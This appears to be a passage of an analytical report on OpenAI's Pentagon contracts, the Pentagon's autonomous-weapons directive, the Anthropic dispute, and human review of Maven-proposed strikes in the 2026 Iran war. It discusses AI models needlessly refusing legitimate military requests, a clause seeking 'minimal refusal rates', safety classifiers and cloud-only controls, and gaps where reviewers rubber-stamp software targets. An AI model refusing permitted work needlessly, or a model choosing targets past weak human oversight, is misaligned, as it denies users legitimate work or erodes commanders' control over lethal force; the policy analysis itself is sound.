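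The growing gap comes partly from what the suppliers have offered and the Pentagon has approved, and not only from officials' lack of ambition. The Pentagon and OpenAI had themselves planned for modest uses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published 17 days before the keynote, proposed summarizing policy documents, drafting contracting materials, and writing internal reports and checklists, much the same tasks that Larson described as left over from 2022. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, with more features to follow, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. One suggested use was filling out travel forms.

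Even for these tasks, checking the tools' output remains a problem. Experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools could make work more efficient but carried risks unless users stayed vigilant (*Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*).

The platform's privacy rules also complicate the feedback Larson wants. OpenAI promised that data from GenAI.mil would stay within the government environment and not be used to train or improve its public or commercial models. This is a sensible protection for military information, but it means OpenAI can't learn from military conversations as it might from ordinary ones. Users and testers have to report failures deliberately, and somebody has to decide what they may pass on.

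### When officials join suppliers

OpenAI's hiring of former officials drew attention again in November 2026, when it hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw a continuing effort by OpenAI to strengthen its relationship and business with the government by hiring senior officials. Lee thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. An official who expects such a job might favor the future employer while still in office, and a former official can use old contacts to win business for the company.

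Lee was talking about Driscoll, and Larson's case differs in some ways. Larson joined OpenAI 17 months after leaving government, although he had gone to Anduril within weeks. Task Force Lima could only make recommendations, and it published its advice to rely on commercial products ten months after he left. Nothing in these sources indicates that he favored either company while in office.

The concern about contacts applies more directly. OpenAI's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, came from the CDAO, Larson's old office. By early 2026 the head of that office was Cameron Stanley, another former chief of Maven. Larson's newer biography and Stanley's each list their subject as chief from 2021 to 2022. A rival company without such a history might reasonably wonder whether it would get the same hearing, though none of this is evidence of favoritism.

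The usual argument for hiring former officials is that companies need people who know how the government works. OpenAI said Driscoll would help its teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions. Larson made a similar point when he joined Arkenstone's board, saying that too many companies "underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier". The slow arrival of ChatGPT Mil suggests that he is right about the difficulty. But the government loses expertise when an official moves to a supplier. The Marine Corps has kept some of Larson's because he is still a colonel in its reserve, serving as an intelligence officer with a staff training program at Quantico.

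## Human judgment over the use of force and OpenAI's Pentagon agreements

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to the armed drones that Anduril sells to the US military, and OpenAI's 2026 agreement on classified networks cites it by number. Its central rule, the human judgment standard, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive dates from 2012. Its latest known revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, while Larson was running the algorithmic warfare directorate. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the revision kept the standard's wording.

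### What the directive requires

A weapon can meet the standard without a person approving each shot. The directive sets conditions on how the military builds, tests and uses the weapon. Developers must test it realistically, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and turn functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

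The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement that Breaking Defense reported at its release. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields them. One exemption from both approvals covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The drone defense that OpenAI and Anduril proposed in 2024 might qualify if it shot down only uncrewed aircraft.

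Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). That is a fair point, since a ship's crew facing a missile salvo has much less time, and far fewer bystanders nearby, than a patrol in a city. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the ambiguity in place. The ambiguity does make the rule hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily show that a weapon allows too little judgment when no one has said how much is enough.

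The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report on weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials acknowledged that these projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The guidelines are broader than the directive, so this is not evidence that any weapon failed to meet the human judgment standard.

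On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but there seem to be no news reports of a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Democrats in Congress worry that the rewrite will weaken human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

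A Senate panel has approved rules that would make the standard more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

### Three ways to attack the same truck

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on what the human operator does in selecting and attacking a target, not on how clever the machine is. For example, if a drone's camera picks up a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher, the category depends mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking the truck.

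In the oldest arrangement, a person selects the target. An analyst studies the video and concludes that a truck is a launcher, an officer decides to attack it, and a missile then steers itself there. The Pentagon calls such a missile semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists "fire and forget" munitions as an example.

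Alternatively, a person may approve a target that a machine proposes. Software scans video of several thousand vehicles, labels one a launcher and recommends a strike, and an officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected the target. But the software determines which truck the officer looks at, and the officer may never see a real launcher that the software missed.

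A person can also supervise a machine that acts without waiting for approval. A commander sends an armed drone to hunt for launchers in a certain area for an hour. It finds the truck and attacks unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted, the drone destroys the truck, whereas a strike that needed a distracted officer's approval would not have happened. With a fully autonomous weapon, the operator gives up control before it chooses a target. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has already used one, the V2U.

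The same aircraft can fit more than one of these descriptions. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning in a supervising role, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly runs what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The safeguard is then partly an operating procedure, which is easier to change than hardware. The directive accounts for this to some extent by requiring weapons designed with both modes to go through the senior review.

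Even the distinction between selecting a target and letting a machine find one can be unclear. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single vehicle. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It's unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if they hit the wrong ones.

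A bigger gap concerns software like Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that proposes targets doesn't fire anything. The human judgment standard may therefore cover a missile but not the software that proposed its target. The person who orders the strike must still obey the law of war, but the directive's testing and design rules might not apply to the software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right, at least for software whose mistakes can get people killed.

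### What is known of Larson's view

Larson is connected to the standard through his office, the CDAO. The 2023 directive gave the CDAO the job of monitoring AI in autonomous weapons and issuing guidance on how to test it. The directive does not mention his directorate, and his colleague Lugo said that Alpha-1 left the software that commands vehicles to other programs.

Larson's reported remarks, from the Google panel in 2023 to his keynote in February 2026, are about reliability, security, infrastructure and purchasing. They don't address who should decide to use force, or whether a person should select targets, approve them or merely supervise. His warning against dropping commercial models into sensitive work is compatible with almost any position on autonomous weapons.

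Larson's colleague Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, has been more explicit. She said in April 2026 that the country would have to educate a generation of analysts and service members to keep applying "appropriate human judgment", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI*. In 2023 Baker was acting under secretary of defense for policy, a post whose holder helps decide whether autonomous weapons go ahead. She said that no large language model, including OpenAI's, was foolproof, but also that AI could end up "revolutionizing the targeting cycle". These are Baker's views, and Larson may not share them.

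### The 2025 contract and the dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI's two-year Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, dates from June 2025, a month before Larson joined the company, so the deal was not his work as an OpenAI employee. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google, xAI and Anthropic also agreed that year to build military prototypes of their models. The intended uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

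Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend these agreements to its classified networks and to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it doubted that the contracts it had seen would uphold those limits. The Trump administration canceled Anthropic's Pentagon contract and blacklisted the company in federal operations. By June the dispute had become a "legal battle", according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

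The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected leaders and the military chain of command, not private companies, answer for the use of force. A commander who plans an operation around a piece of software also needs to know that its supplier won't switch it off halfway through. Trump's June memorandum turned this into a general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as inviting companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands to work more closely with it.

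The "lawful purposes" formula is weak because the main American restraint specific to autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy directive. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the president has told it to. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use therefore agrees to some uses that the Pentagon has yet to define. Anthropic's position also has a drawback, because it leaves a company's executives to decide which lawful military operations may use their product.

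### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day after Larson's keynote. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, does not mention Larson. He ran OpenAI's government business at the time, so he may well have been involved, but his job title does not show what he negotiated or whether he approved of the result.

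OpenAI announced three "red lines" that barred the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as social credit scores. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that it opposed labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

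The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red line on weapons. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This leaves open the cases where nothing requires human control, and the directive permits some autonomous weapons. The clause also appears to allow a model to recommend a strike on the truck for an officer to approve, because the model would not be directing anything independently.

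OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons and surveillance as they stood when it signed, so use of its models would have to meet those standards even if the government later relaxed them. The published extract only partly supports this, because it cites the directive with its 2023 date in a sentence about testing but refers to "Department policy" with no date in the sentence about human control. OpenAI published only extracts, so other clauses may settle the point.

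OpenAI also relies on safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It runs its own safety controls, including programs called classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government, and OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

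Cloud-only supply is the most concrete of these safeguards. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data center, and lost links are one of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon. But OpenAI goes too far when it argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, not by where the computer is. Where the connection holds, a remote model could in principle choose targets for a networked weapon, and the classifiers and cleared staff would then have to catch that use.

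Those controls may also conflict with the June memorandum. In February OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety controls and could update its classifiers. If an update made the model decline a task it used to perform, officials could reasonably call that a material change or a degradation. The memorandum requires the government's knowledge and approval for such a change. OpenAI wrote its account more than three months before the memorandum, so it could not address this.

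The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, suggesting that constrained monitoring was acceptable. An amendment announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. This is a real improvement, although "intentionally" leaves room for argument about information on Americans that officials collect while looking for someone else. The amendment did not satisfy everyone, and on 6 March protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol.

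### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 Biddle published Pentagon documents that The Intercept had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One was an updated version of the 2025 prototype contract, labelled P00003, which included a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request because of its training or its developer's rules. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version labelled P00003. That was three weeks before the agreement on classified networks, so the clause can't be assumed to apply to that later deal.

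Both sides deny that OpenAI accepted the clause. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

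OpenAI confirmed in its explanation that the Pentagon asked for the language. Whether the company signed it is still disputed. The lawyer's first answer is some evidence that OpenAI signed, but a lawyer working from the same mistaken file would have given the same answer. Publishing the signed clause would settle the dispute.

The request is partly reasonable. Military staff have ordinary reasons to ask about explosives, poisons and enemy tactics, and a model trained for the public may refuse to summarize a report on bomb damage. But a refusal rate counts justified and needless refusals together. Suppose a model declines 50 of 1,000 requests, 45 needlessly and five because the request is unlawful. Cutting refusals to zero would fix the 45 mistakes but also remove the five justified refusals. A better requirement would set separate targets for the two kinds, and testers would need examples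 of requests the model should refuse.

### Human review in the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran put human approval of machine proposals under far more pressure than Maven's early trials had. US forces, using Maven, reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer reviewing them all in turn could hardly have done more than glance at each.

But different teams can review targets at the same time. Fifty teams sharing the work would have had 72 minutes for each target. Planners can also study an air base for months before a war starts, while a truck with a launcher may drive off in ten minutes. The total number of targets doesn't show how many Maven proposed, how many were new that day, or how long anyone spent on each. It is good evidence that the campaign moved fast, but by itself it does little to show that people merely rubber-stamped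 the software's choices.

Small error rates still matter at this scale. In a hypothetical case where 5% of 1,000 proposals were wrong and reviewers caught four out of five of the mistakes, ten wrong targets would get past review. Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong far more often, but they came from much older models.

More time would not help a reviewer without new information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, because machines calculate probabilities and do not judge. His story only partly supports this,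 since a person made the decision with a good deal of information. Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have helped.

The same applies to an officer looking at Maven's screen. If the officer sees only the image the software used and the label it assigned, agreeing with the label adds little. To check it properly, the officer needs information the software did not have, such as data from a second sensor, a recent report from the ground or a list of nearby schools and hospitals. The officer also needs the authority to say no without having to justify the delay. The Senate panel wants records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets, but investigators would also need to know how often reviewers rejected a proposal and how long they took. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking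 carefully, and commanders could find out which by slipping known false targets into an exercise.
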